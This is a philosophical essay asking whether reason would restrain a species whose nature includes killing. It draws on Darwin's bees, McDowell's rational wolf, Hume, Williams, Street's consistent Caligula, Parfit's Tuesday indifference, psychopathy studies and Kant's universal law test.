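Darwin in effect accepts Cobbe's distinction and claims that the bees only apply a familiar principle in strange conditions. But "serve the community" and "love your neighbour" are different principles. The drone is a neighbour, so on Cobbe's principle his death counts against killing him, whatever the hive gains, whereas to a worker whose only principle is to serve the hive, he matters only as long as he is useful.

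The science writer Arabella Buckley, who had defended Darwin in 1871, described this difference ten years later in *Life and Her Children*. Ants, she wrote, are devoted to the community much more than to one another, and feel no sympathy for each other as individuals. She thought that personal affection developed only in animals with backbones, and that their concern for the group grows out of it. This offers some reassurance about human beings, though chimpanzees also have backbones and sometimes kill one another. It doesn't answer the question about bees, because an insect that acquired reason would start without the sympathy she relied on.

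Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher who thought we should promote the general happiness, reviewed Cobbe's book in June 1872. He thought she had misread Darwin, who meant only that different actions would promote the general happiness in different circumstances. He also felt sure that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question".

Darwin took this up in his second edition, in 1874. He pointed out that many of the peoples he called savages dealt with the population question by killing baby girls, among other methods, so he doubted that a reasoning bee's solution would be milder. This is fair evidence about reason, since the people he had in mind could reason as well as he could. But it weakens his answer to Cobbe, as Hallvard Lillehammer points out in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*. Darwin had defended the bees on the ground that their instincts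 serve the community. Unless he could show that female infanticide does not, he would have to approve of it too, which he probably would not have wanted to do.

Human history supports Sidgwick over Darwin in one respect, since many societies now limit their numbers by contraception, which is milder than infanticide by human standards. But human parents usually have strong feelings against killing a baby, so they have a reason to welcome an alternative. A superior bee would look for a milder solution only if she minded killing drones. If she cared only about the hive, and sparing the drones used up its honey, she would have no reason to spare them.

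Sidgwick's own ethics gives a reason why a rational bee should object to killing drones. He held that a few principles are as evident to reason as the axioms of arithmetic, including the principle that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good matters more than any other's. If he was right, a bee who saw no objection to killing drones would be like a bee who had failed to grasp a mathematical truth, and her failure to see it would be no evidence against it. A "superior" bee would then be one who could see, among other things, that a drone's good counts.

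Lillehammer doubts that this works. The axiom is that everyone's good matters equally, but it doesn't define anyone's good, which Darwin measured by health and vigour and Sidgwick by happiness. Sidgwick also thought it evident that one ought to aim at one's own good. He admitted that, without an afterlife to compensate people for their sacrifices, the two principles would sometimes conflict in ways that could not be resolved by reason. So even a bee who grasped all his axioms might be unable to decide by reason between her own good and her brother's.

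### The rational wolf

Darwin thought that instinct would keep much of its authority after an animal acquired reason. In an 1874 letter that the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, he says that the lower social animals are under a kind of obligation not to kill each other habitually, because their species could not otherwise live in society. He asks whether this obligation would not remain largely instinctive when such an animal first became able to approve or disapprove of its own conduct.

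Philippa Foot's theory counts an idle wolf as defective. As Levy observes, she would say the same of a honeybee that does not dance to show the others where food is, even if the bee itself loses nothing. In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), the philosopher John McDowell gives a reason to doubt that a wolf with reason would keep the ends natural to wolves. He imagines a wolf that has acquired reason and can therefore think about ways of behaving that do not come naturally to wolves, and choose one of them. It notices that it could idle through the hunt and still take a share of the meat, and it wonders why it should do anything else.

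Suppose someone tells a rational wolf that wolves need to hunt together. The wolf already knows this and is asking what it should do itself. McDowell compares the claim that human beings have 32 teeth, which is a sound description of the species but doesn't imply that a particular person has 32. Similarly, the fact that wolves need cooperation does not imply that this wolf needs to cooperate today. Foot can still call a wolf that doesn't help with the hunt defective, but that wolf can agree and ask why this should matter to it.

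McDowell argues that facts about a species cannot, on their own, give its rational members their reasons. He does not conclude that the wolf should idle. He thinks a good upbringing gives people a *second nature*, habits of thought and feeling that let them notice real reasons to be just or brave. They can criticise those habits, but only a few at a time and while relying on the rest, as sailors might repair a ship at sea.

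This is a problem for the anti-human objection as much as for Foot. Someone might tell a rational lion that killing cubs is how lions come to have young of their own. The lion could reply that it knows how lions live and is trying to decide whether to live like that. So the relativist cannot conclude that a being has reason to kill just because killing serves the ends of its kind.

The reply to the anti-humans also becomes weaker, because it assumes that a creature's natural ends determine what is good for it. A defender could keep that assumption and say that McDowell's wolf is asking about its reasons, not about its good. But then a creature could have a good that gives it no reason to act, and showing that murder is bad for an anti-human would no longer show that it had reason to stop. McDowell's own account of reasons does not exclude anti-humans either, because a lion brought up among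 killers would also acquire a second nature and feel that it had learned to notice real reasons.

### A rider on a horse, or a different animal

These disagreements reflect two views of what an animal gains when it becomes rational, which the philosopher Matthew Boyle sets out in *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016). On the *additive* view, a rational animal perceives and desires much as other animals do, but can also inspect and steer its perceptions and desires. On the *transformative* view, which Boyle defends, becoming rational changes what perceiving and desiring are.

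Thirst is a simple example. On the additive picture, a thirsty woman has the same thirst as her dog, plus an ability to think about it. On the transformative picture, the thirst itself is different. Drinking seems to her worth doing, and she can explain why, or decide to finish her walk first or fast until sunset. Nothing in the dog's thirst corresponds to this. Christine Korsgaard relied on a similar idea in her reply to Bernard Williams, where she said that reason shapes everything human beings do.

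Darwin's bees fit the additive picture. Their instincts stay the same, and with memory, language and comparison, the strongest and most lasting of those instincts act as a conscience. Cobbe also held an additive picture. In an essay on the brain she wrote that "we are not Centaurs, steed and rider in one, but horsemen". She thought the brain runs by itself when the conscious self lets it, and that the self takes control when it chooses. Darwin thought the self's moral directions come from the animal's own instincts, whereas Cobbe thought they come from a moral law that binds every rational being, whatever its animal nature.

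Boyle raises two difficulties for views like these. If desire belongs entirely to the animal part, it seems to reach the reasoning part as a push from outside, and it is unclear how a push could be a reason to act. It is also unclear why the thinker and the animal should count as one creature. Descartes faced similar problems when he divided people into minds and bodies.

There is also evidence for the additive picture. Someone who knows that a house spider is harmless may still be terrified of it, which suggests that reason has little effect on some fears. Infants perceive and want things before they can reason, and other animals do so without being able to reason at all. It would be surprising if nothing of this survived in human adults. A defender of the transformative picture can answer that the person's fear of the spider is unreasonable and that the person knows it, whereas a horse's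 fear of a plastic bag cannot be unreasonable in the same sense.

On Boyle's transformative picture, which builds on Michael Thompson's work on life forms, "rational" describes the way a rational creature has all its other features. It is not one more feature of the kind a monograph on the umbrella jelly would list. But if practical reason can differ from one life form to another, as Thompson thinks, a wolf that became rational would have been transformed into a rational *wolf*, and its being a wolf might still shape what it found reasonable.

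### Eight out of ten

A species that cannot survive without killing some of its young is the hardest case for anyone who hopes that reason would restrain an animal's nature.

1. Each pair of parents has ten young every autumn, and no pair can have fewer. The food they can store will keep two young alive until spring. If they share it among all ten, all ten starve.
2. So the parents kill eight, as they have always done. Pairs that spare all ten leave no descendants. The killing plays as large a part in the life of the species as hunting does in the life of wolves.
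3. The species becomes rational. Parents can now count the stores, foresee the winter and ask whether they should do what their own parents did.
4. Centuries later they learn to grow enough food for all ten.

While food is short, the case is less of a threat to morality than it looks. The choice is between two survivors and none, and the eight will die whatever happens. Many human beings would think it permissible and even kind to kill them quickly, so Cobbe could say that benevolence requires it in these conditions. Others, such as those who agree with Elizabeth Anscombe that one must never intentionally kill the innocent, would let all ten die. Human beings in the same position would face the same dilemma, and choosing to kill would not give a species a murderous nature.

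The invention of farming is the real test, because from then on the killing saves nobody. What happens next depends on what reason adds:

| What reason is | While food is short | Once there is food for ten |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for an unchanged drive to kill young | They kill eight, and get better at it | They go on killing |
| A tool for an unchanged drive to raise young | They kill eight | They stop |
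| An ability to question every drive | They may kill, refuse, or look for another way | They may stop or go on |
| An ability that includes concern for others | They kill only if nothing else will save anyone | They stop, or they reason badly |

The additive picture does not by itself predict cruelty. A bird that pushes some of its young out of the nest may have a drive to push or a drive to raise chicks, and we can't tell which while pushing is the only way to raise any. If rational parents have kept a drive to raise young, they will welcome farming because it lets them feed all their chicks. If they have kept a drive to kill, they may think farming is wrong because it removes the need to kill.

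Foot's theory helps somewhat here, because the killing no longer does for the species what it did before the invention of farming. Her followers could say that it has become useless, or that it is now a defect. But a practice can acquire new uses. If parents had come to trust only neighbours who had killed their own young, the killing would now hold their society together, much as keeping promises helps hold ours together.

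The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined something similar in his story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). Its aliens eat most of their children and regard this as the core of morality, although they are advanced enough to have starships. When they meet human beings, they urge them to eat their own babies, out of what seems to be sincere moral concern. The story makes such creatures easy to picture, but that is weak evidence that they are possible in the strict sense, since readers could also easily follow a novel set on a planet where water contains three hydrogen atoms.

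### Asking why, and being free to answer

On the transformative picture, a parent in the farming age can ask why she should kill eight of her young. If someone answers that her kind has always done it, or that it is her nature, she can accept this as a fact and, like McDowell's wolf, still ask whether to go on. This helps those who think anti-humans are impossible, because the mere fact that a creature's life form includes killing no longer settles what the creature has reason to do.

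But she can ask the same about every other answer. If someone tells her that the young are in pain and want to live, she can ask why that should matter to her. She may find that it matters a great deal. Or she may think it over carefully, remember being one of the two survivors herself, and conclude that the old way is beautiful and worth the deaths. Reflecting on her ends can therefore lead her to keep them.

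Conversation might make a difference. Darwin wrote that nobody would think of interfering with the killing of the brothers, but in a hive of reasoning bees the brothers surely would. They could ask their sisters to justify it, so Aristotle had a point when he linked speech to a sense of justice. Newborns, however, cannot argue, and even an eloquent drone might fail to persuade a sister who cared only about the hive, because she could understand why his death would be bad for him without seeing that as a reason to spare him.

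To prove that the sister must change her mind about killing her brother, a defender of the impossibility claim has to show that his death matters for anyone who reasons properly, whatever they care about. Kant and many others have tried to establish something like this. If they are right, the sister has made a mistake as definite as a counting error, but if they are wrong, she may have reasoned perfectly and still have no reason to spare him.

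## Rationality as consistency, and the consistent torturer

Whether the worker bee who kills her brother has reasoned badly depends on what we count as reasoning. On the narrowest view, *thin rationality*, a being is rational if its beliefs and aims are consistent and it chooses effective means to its aims, whatever they are. On a richer view, *thick rationality*, a rational being also responds to what there is good reason to do, so some aims are mistakes even if they are consistent with its other aims.

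If rationality is thin, the reply to the anti-humans fails at its central premise, that rationality brings the same virtues wherever it occurs. Decision theory shows why. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for consistent preferences in the 1940s. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. They proved that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some numerical function *u*. The converse also holds, so anyone who maximises the expected value of such a function has consistent preferences. Suppose the function is

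*u* = *a* × (my own welfare) + *b* × (other people's welfare).

A kind person has a positive *b*, an indifferent person has a *b* of zero, and someone who wants others to suffer has a negative *b*. The conditions allow *b* to have any sign, so a nurse and a torturer can both meet them perfectly. A torturer can also be prudent and brave, the two virtues that even a devil species would need.

### Hume's finger

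The classic defence of the thin view is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world, such as a belief, can be true or false. A passion such as anger does not represent the world. It is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it cannot contradict the facts. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on one's finger.

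Reason can still correct a passion indirectly. If a man is afraid because he falsely believes there is a burglar downstairs, his fear goes when he learns the truth. If he has chosen a means that won't get him what he wants, he changes his plan when he finds out. But no such discovery need change the mind of someone who knows exactly what a killing involves and wants it anyway.

Hume thought cruelty a vice, because people who consider it from a general point of view sympathise with the victim and disapprove. He also doubted that anyone is cruel for cruelty's sake, writing that "absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice has never perhaps place in any human breast". So on his account human beings condemn murder because of sympathy, not reason. This gives us no argument against the anti-humans, because sympathy is part of the nature of a particular kind of animal, and another kind might lack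 it.

The weak point in Hume's argument is the claim that passions represent nothing. Fear seems to present its object as dangerous, and according to a medieval maxim that Geach accepted, whatever we want appears to us as good in some way. If so, a desire to torture could be mistaken, since torture might not be good in the way it appears. But to show that it is mistaken, Hume's opponents would still have to supply a truth about what is good that doesn't depend on the torturer's desires.

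### The husband who does not care

Bernard Williams gave reason more to do than Hume had. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) he allowed that good deliberation includes imagining what an outcome would be like, finding a way to combine two projects and noticing what one cares about most. He also allowed it to start from loyalties and habits of evaluation as well as selfish desires. But he thought it had to start from something that already moves the person. His argument goes roughly like this:

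1. If a consideration is a reason for someone to act, it must be possible for that person to act because of it.
2. Nobody acts because of a consideration that does not move them at all.
3. So if it does not move them now, it must be something that would move them if they deliberated well.
4. Deliberation cannot produce a new motive from nothing. It has to work from the motives a person already has.
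5. So a consideration that connects with nothing a person cares about is not a reason for that person.

Williams later applied this to a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, because she is his wife, and he answers that he doesn't care. Suppose this is true, and nothing else he cares about would lead him to treat her better. Williams was willing to call such a man ungrateful, selfish and brutal, and to say that it would be better if he were nicer. He denied only that the man has a reason to be nicer that he fails to see. Blame still has some force with most people, because they want the respect of people they respect, but this man has no such wish.

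The step from the second claim to the third is open to doubt. John McDowell pointed out that people sometimes come to care about something through a change more like a conversion than a deduction. A man who had gone through such a change might see a reason that had been there all along. Williams could answer that the man had not reasoned badly before the change, since he had not overlooked any step he could have taken.

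Williams's view is also awkward for the Aristotelian relativist. It makes a creature's reasons depend on what motivates it, so the ends of its species matter only if they affect its motives. A soft-hearted anti-human could have good reason to spare a neighbour even if killing him would fulfil its nature, but an anti-human with the motives usual in its species would have no such reason.

### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

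Ancient historians describe the Roman emperor Caligula as cruel and erratic. In a 1999 discussion of Christine Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from the nature of agency, the American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who is cruel but not erratic. This Caligula aims solely to maximise the suffering of others. He has no false beliefs about his victims, his aims don't conflict, and he chooses the best means to them. Gibbard thought such a character perfectly coherent.

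On Gibbard's theory, to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. We can therefore condemn Caligula's aims as irrational without claiming that he has made a mistake of logic or fact.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) outlines the main views of the consistent torturer. Followers of Kant think he could not exist. Humeans think he could exist and would have a reason to torture. Realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, think he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values.

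Caligula belongs to our species, so he is not quite an anti-human, and a follower of Philippa Foot can call him a defective human being. Anti-humans would be a whole species with aims like his, and they would not be defective, because those aims would fit their nature. Caligula still gives us a reason to think that cruelty and clear reasoning can exist in one mind. If they can, being rational does not rule out being an anti-human.

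### Street's defence of the eccentrics

Most philosophers who mention Caligula treat him as an embarrassment for any theory that allows him a reason to torture. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, accepts that he would have one. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) she calls him and similar characters "ideally coherent eccentrics". Her theory, which she calls Humean constructivism, is set out step by step in Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*:

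1. To value something is to take certain facts as reasons for acting.
2. Some rules are part of what valuing is. Suppose a woman thinks she must get to Rome at once and knows that she can get there only by plane. She cannot also think, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to board a plane. If she says this, she has not really judged that she must go, just as a "parent" without children is not a parent.
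3. These rules also work with facts that the person doesn't know. An organism that values only its survival has a reason to avoid a poisonous plant even if it takes the plant for food. An organism that values only its own death has a reason to eat it.
4. A judgement about a person's reasons is true if it follows, by these rules, from that person's other values together with the facts. There is no further standard for it to meet.
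5. The rules do not say what to value. The organism that values its death has made no mistake in doing so.
6. So if torture is what all of Caligula's values support, he has conclusive reason to torture.

Realists object to the fourth step, which Street defends with an argument about evolution. Guardo gives a clear version in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. Natural selection greatly influenced which things human beings value. If there are also truths about value that don't depend on what anyone values, and selection had nothing to do with them, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched them, and we should expect most of our values to be wrong. The realist might say instead that our ancestors survived because they could detect these truths. Street replies that there is a simpler explanation, since creatures who cared for their young, for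 example, left more descendants whether or not caring for one's young is good. She concludes that we should give up the idea that there are independent truths about value.

Street thinks that every agent, however odd, has conclusive reason to accept this argument, and so that her theory is the one conclusion all points of view share. Guardo argues that Street can't claim this, because on her view reasons for belief also depend on a person's values. Guardo imagines a believer, Shannon, who does not prefer simple scientific hypotheses, or who refuses to draw a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. Shannon would have no conclusive reason to accept Street's argument. If Guardo is right, Street's theory implies that two coherent species might disagree about how to do science as well as about murder.

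### What the coherent torturer would be like

Street thinks we should not trust our horror at the claim that Caligula has a reason to torture, and she offers several explanations for that horror.

When we imagine a consistent torturer, we tend to picture a human tyrant. A real tyrant has parents, habits, old friendships and a wish to be admired, and some of these conflict with cruelty. We are right to think that he is probably making a mistake by the standard of his own values. For Gibbard's Caligula, all his beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony, which is unlikely in any actual human. Street thinks that if we imagined Caligula in full and vivid detail, his reasons would seem less absurd.

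It takes some effort to imagine a consistent Caligula. Since the dead do not suffer, a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible would seldom kill anyone. He would want a large population and good doctors. He would enjoy people's company only as an opportunity to make them suffer, and he would regret the cure of a disease unless the cure left people in pain for longer. Imagined in this detail, he no longer resembles any emperor, and it is easier to believe that his reasons differ from ours. But the detail makes his reasons easier to understand without making them any better, and a realist would say that Street has explained only why he causes suffering.

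Street denies that "he has a reason to torture" gives Caligula permission, though we may also hear it that way. Nothing in his values gives the rest of us a reason to share them, and we can condemn him and would be right to stop him. She adds that we should set aside what the phrase "moral reasons" suggests, because the reasons morality recognises may not be the same as the reasons a particular being has overall. Caligula's conduct could then be immoral even though he had conclusive reason for it. This position is coherent, but it gives up an assumption many people hold dear, that whoever acts immorally has gone wrong in some way that ought to matter to *them*.

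Guardo quotes Street as saying that the similarities between human beings' reasons depend on "a shared human nature", which might have been different. This brings Street close to Foot's followers, although she starts from what individuals value and they start from the life form. The blogger exapologist (2013) combines the two approaches in *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, suggesting that natural selection gives each species its basic values and that these give all its members reasons that do not depend on their passing wishes. On that view, human beings have a strong reason not to torture, but a species that selection had shaped differently might not.

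### Pain on a future Tuesday

The title of Street's paper refers to a character in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), whose case is the best reason to think that consistency is not enough for rationality. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mild one next Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be just as bad on Tuesday as on any other day, and that he will be the one to feel it. He has no superstition about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone.

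His preferences need not contradict one another when he makes the choice, and he takes effective means to his ends. Parfit still thought him irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less. Most readers agree. If they are right, some patterns of concern are mistaken even when they are perfectly consistent, and the thin account of rationality is incomplete.

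Street replies that our judgement depends on how we fill in the story. In one version the man's preferences change at midnight, so that he wakes on Tuesday horrified by what he has arranged. She thinks his earlier and later selves are then effectively at war, and what troubles us may be the way one treats the other. In another version he stays indifferent on the day itself, because a bizarre evolutionary history has given him a mind in which pain stops being troubling every seventh day. He still feels the pain, but without distress, as a meditating monk might feel hot coals. Booking the operation for a Tuesday then seems less foolish.

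Richard Chappell replies in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Street has changed the example. Her man avoids suffering like everyone else but happens not to suffer on Tuesdays. To test this, Chappell imagines a machine that can give the man either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will first trick him into believing it is Wednesday, so that his usual detachment doesn't help. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original character.

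This looks like a good reply. Street could insist that the man who chooses the machine on Tuesday is strange but not mistaken, but she can no longer argue, as she did with Caligula, that a fuller description makes the man seem reasonable.

A defender of the impossibility claim can use Parfit's example to show that some consistent concerns are irrational, but still needs a separate argument that Caligula's cruelty is one of them. Parfit's man ignores a difference that matters to him on every other day of the week. Caligula treats other people's pain differently from his own, and it isn't obvious that the line between two people is as arbitrary as the line between Tuesday and Wednesday. Even Sidgwick's axioms include one that each of us should aim at our own good.

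### What the critics of Street can show

Greif makes five objections to Street's theory, and most of them weaken her account of ordinary people more than her account of Caligula. When a person's values conflict, Street gives priority to those the person holds most strongly, because they are more truly the person's own. Greif replies with the example of Joe, who values a long life more than smoking but smokes anyway. Joe may be valuing things badly, but he still values them, so the priority rule is a substantive standard of the kind Street promised to do without, rather than part of what valuing is.

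Caligula's values don't conflict, so he needs no such rule. But Street needs it to say that an ordinary sadist, who also loves his sister and wants to be trusted, is wrong by his own standards. Without it, nothing determines whether his cruelty or his affections should give way.

Greif adds that when someone like Alex, another smoker, says "To hell with it!" and lights a cigarette, Street cannot tell whether he has betrayed his values or just changed them. He also describes a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who gave up his racism without learning any new facts. If nothing in the man's old values counted decisively against his racism, then on Street's theory he had no conclusive reason to leave at the time, and he is mistaken if he now thinks he did. Likewise, a reformed Caligula could be glad that he had changed, but he could not truly say that he should have stopped sooner.

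*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a muddled customer in a café who judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. On Street's account, such a direct conflict means that she has made neither judgement, so she seems to have no reason to choose either dish, even though the same theory gives Caligula conclusive reason to torture people.

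Some of Street's allies accept the relativism and try to make it easier to live with. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, argues that Caligula is no great problem for her theory if we understand disagreement properly. On the view of language that Barros favours, Caligula and his critics can contradict each other about the same claim even though its truth depends on a point of view. This would explain why an argument with him feels like a real argument, though the view gives neither side a way to win it.

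*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, makes the criticism that bears most directly on Caligula. Suppose Ann judges that Ben must get to Rome at once, and flying is the only way. By the rules of judging, Ann is committed to thinking that Ben has a reason to fly. Nobody would infer that Ben *does* have a reason to fly, because Ann may be wrong about Ben. If Ann instead judges that she herself must get to Rome, it is unclear why we should infer that she has a reason to fly from her being committed to thinking so. Street has to assume that a person's own values determine that person's reasons, which is a substantive claim about reasons, not a rule of valuing.

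So Caligula's coherence shows only that he is committed to *thinking* he should torture people, not that he should. A description of a consistent torturer, however detailed, therefore can't establish that he has good reason to torture. Street can still use her argument from evolution to ask the realist how we could have come to know a truth that Caligula has missed, and I don't think the handout's point answers that.

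Street has more recently looked for a mistake in cruelty. In a lecture at the University of Kansas, *On Recognizing Oneself in Others*, she compares failing to value others equally to seeing a stranger in a mirror before realising that it is you. The Bates Student's *Street Explains the Difference Between “Me” and “Not Me”* reports an example from her talk at Bates College, in which a hiker called Victoria has broken her leg and a passer-by called Sadie finds this funny and wants to make it worse. Drawing on Buddhist and other meditative traditions, Street suggests that "I" refers to the presence of awareness, which is as much in Victoria as in Sadie. Sadie would then be like the shopper in the philosopher John Perry's story, who follows a trail of spilled sugar round a supermarket before realising that the torn bag is his own.

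This is an ingenious way to criticise Sadie within the limits of thin rationality, because she would be wrong about a fact and the correction would appeal to a concern for herself that she already has. But it requires us to accept that what is present in all of us is the same thing, and two lamps can both give light without being the same lamp. It would also fail with a creature that wanted suffering wherever it occurred, including its own. It might work well on Gibbard's Caligula, though, because his only aim is to hurt *others*, and he could not pursue that aim if there were no others.

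### Reason in the service of shameful ends

The American philosopher Warren Quinn, whose question about the value of practical rationality changed Foot's mind, made a different argument against thin rationality. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, published after he died in 1991, he pointed out that we normally treat practical rationality as an authority. Showing that an act would be irrational gives someone a strong reason against it, and we think of practical reason as the excellence that governs the rest of our conduct. But thin rationality could very efficiently direct a person to do something shameful. Quinn thought that nothing capable of this could have the authority we give to practical reason, and he concluded that practical reason must include some sense of which ends are worth pursuing.

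Quinn also argued that a bare wish gives nobody a reason. He imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, but not because he wants to hear music or news or to avoid silence. Quinn thought this disposition gives the man no reason at all to turn on the next radio, because he sees nothing good in doing it. If a wish guides us by making something seem good, then we can always ask whether it really is good, and we can ask this about Caligula's wishes too.

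A Humean can give up the premise about authority. Strength is useful to the person who has it, and the existence of strong burglars doesn't show that strength must include honesty. Consistency might be useful in the same way, without including any moral virtue. This seems a fair answer to Quinn's question about why anyone should value thin rationality, since an agent with any aims at all will find it useful. But it doesn't explain the radio man, and Street in particular has to account for him. She might say that he doesn't value turning on radios, since he takes no fact as a reason for it. But Caligula does take the pain of his victims as a reason, so that reply doesn't count against him.

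Starting from Quinn's question, Foot proposed a different order of explanation. In *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), she discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who wrote to his parents that he was about to be executed for refusing to join the SS. His refusal satisfied no selfish interest. Someone who already has a theory of rationality based on desire or self-interest will ask how it could have been rational. Foot thinks this is the wrong place to start, because no such theory is more secure than our judgement that he acted well.

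If morality has to be justified by a thin standard of rationality, the justification will often fail, and Caligula will sometimes count as rational. He is irrational from the start if being moved by other people's claims is part of what rationality is.

But this defeats Caligula only because he is human. Foot's view is species-relative, so for a species that lives by preying on its neighbours, killing them might be part of practical reason. Quinn holds that practical reason must never serve shameful ends if it is to have authority. His demand does not mention our species, but he does not prove that every rational being must share our sense of what is shameful. An anti-human might agree with Quinn but think it shameful to spare a neighbour.

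A defender could also win by definition, as with the word "murder", by refusing to call anything rational unless it cared about justice. Anti-humans would then be impossible *as rational animals*, but the objector could still ask whether they could exist as animals that speak, plan, do mathematics and criticise one another's reasons. To avoid this, the defender needs to show that anything that can do those things already has the capacity to recognise a neighbour's death as a reason against killing him.

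### Do callous people reason badly?

Some people seem to care very little about others, and psychologists have studied how they reason about right and wrong. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, a lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsive behaviour. Researchers usually assess prisoners for it on a 20-item checklist, using an interview and official files.

The early evidence suggested a defect in moral understanding. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates of British high-security hospitals. He asked them about acts that hurt someone, such as hitting, and acts that only break a convention, such as talking in class. Small children can tell these apart, and think that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. The psychopaths did not distinguish them in the usual way. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of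 convention as just as wrong whatever the rules said, perhaps to show the researcher that they had reformed.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) removed that incentive by telling 109 prisoners how many acts belonged in each group before they sorted them, so exaggerating no longer helped. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) found that 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people judged moral dilemmas in much the same way, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. With only 14 psychopaths, however, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

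A meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of about 0.16 with unusual decisions in moral dilemmas and about 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. These correlations account for roughly 3 per cent and 1 per cent of the differences between people, which is far too little to support the idea that callous people are callous *because* they cannot reason about morality.

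These tests mostly measure whether people can say what others consider wrong. They don't measure whether someone has overlooked a reason not to hurt people, which is what Quinn and Street disagree about. A Humean and a realist could both accept these results. The Humean would say that the psychopath understands morality but lacks the motive to act on it, and the realist would say that he can recite the reasons without grasping their force.

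Psychopaths are also poor examples of thin rationality. In an experiment that Joseph Newman, Mark Patterson and David Kosson published in 1987, prisoners played a card game for money in which losing cards became steadily more common. Psychopaths tended to keep playing long after stopping would have earned them more. They did much better when they had to wait five seconds after each result before playing again. They wanted the money but were bad at getting it, so they are not coherent Caligulas. This fits Street's remark that her conditions are unlikely to be true of any real person.

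A single well-documented torturer who reasoned superbly, knew all the facts and had no conflicting values would show that a consistent torturer is possible. But evidence about human beings could never show that one is impossible. Even if every callous human being reasoned badly, the cause might be something in the human brain that affects both sympathy and judgement, and a creature with a different brain might lack sympathy and still reason well.

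## Arguments that reason commits every agent to morality

An argument about reason itself might show that every torturer has made a mistake, even though no study of callous people could show that a consistent torturer is impossible. It would supply the step missing from the reply to the anti-humans, that rationality brings the same virtues wherever it occurs. Philosophers who think such an argument exists hold the *reason-as-such view*, on which some moral norms come from rationality itself and bind every rational being. Immanuel Kant made the classic attempt at one, and the American philosophers Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard made the best-known modern attempts.

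### Kant on rational beings who are not human

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that a moral law must apply to all rational beings. His example is the command not to lie, which binds other rational beings as well as humans. He therefore refused to base morality on human nature. If people ought to help one another only because humans feel sympathy, a species without sympathy would have no such duty, and Kant thought that a duty that depended on such a feeling would not be a moral one.

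Kant held that God, whose will is perfectly good, always does what the moral law requires and is never unjust, so the word "ought" does not apply to him. Aristotle's gods, by contrast, have no use for justice. In his *Anthropology* (1798), Kant imagined creatures on another planet who could think only aloud, and he could not see how they would live in peace unless they were all as pure as angels. Thinking aloud would make it very hard for them to deceive anyone, but it would not give them a different moral law.

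Kant's most important remark for the debate about anti-humans is in a note to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). He writes that, for all we can tell, the most rational being in the world might calculate superbly how to satisfy its desires without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. If the law were not already in us, no amount of reasoning would produce it. So Kant did not think thin rationality was enough to bind a creature to morality. He thought the law binds creatures whose reason can by itself move them to act, whatever they desire. On his view, an anti-human that could only calculate would be dangerous but not wicked. An anti-human that can also criticise its own desires, as a rational animal can, is a harder case.

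### Killing for gain as a universal law

Kant called the basic principle of morality the *categorical imperative*, a command that applies to people whatever they want. He gave several formulas for it, including the formula of universal law, which requires people to act only on a *maxim* that they can also will to be a universal law. A maxim combines an act with its purpose. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which translates the test into formal logic, uses the example of Karli, who makes a false promise to Jan to get money for a journey. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and Karli could not get money by making one. She cannot will her maxim to be a universal law, because that law would defeat her purpose.

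Killing for gain does not fail the test as clearly as false promising does. The maxim is "I will kill a neighbour who has harmed nobody, in order to have his goods." A false promise works only while people trust promises, but a killer can carry off a dead man's goods however common killing becomes. Korsgaard has answered that the killer wants to keep the goods, and if everyone killed for goods, somebody would soon kill him for his. He also has other plans that require him to stay alive, so he cannot consistently will a law that lets anyone kill him.

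A human murderer therefore fails the test, and so does an anti-human with the same wishes. But they fail because the law conflicts with their own purposes, so the result depends on what those purposes are. Some anti-humans might think of property as loot that passes to whoever can take it, hope to die at a neighbour's hands, and be ashamed to die in bed. One of them could will that everyone kill for gain, because this would not frustrate anything it wants.

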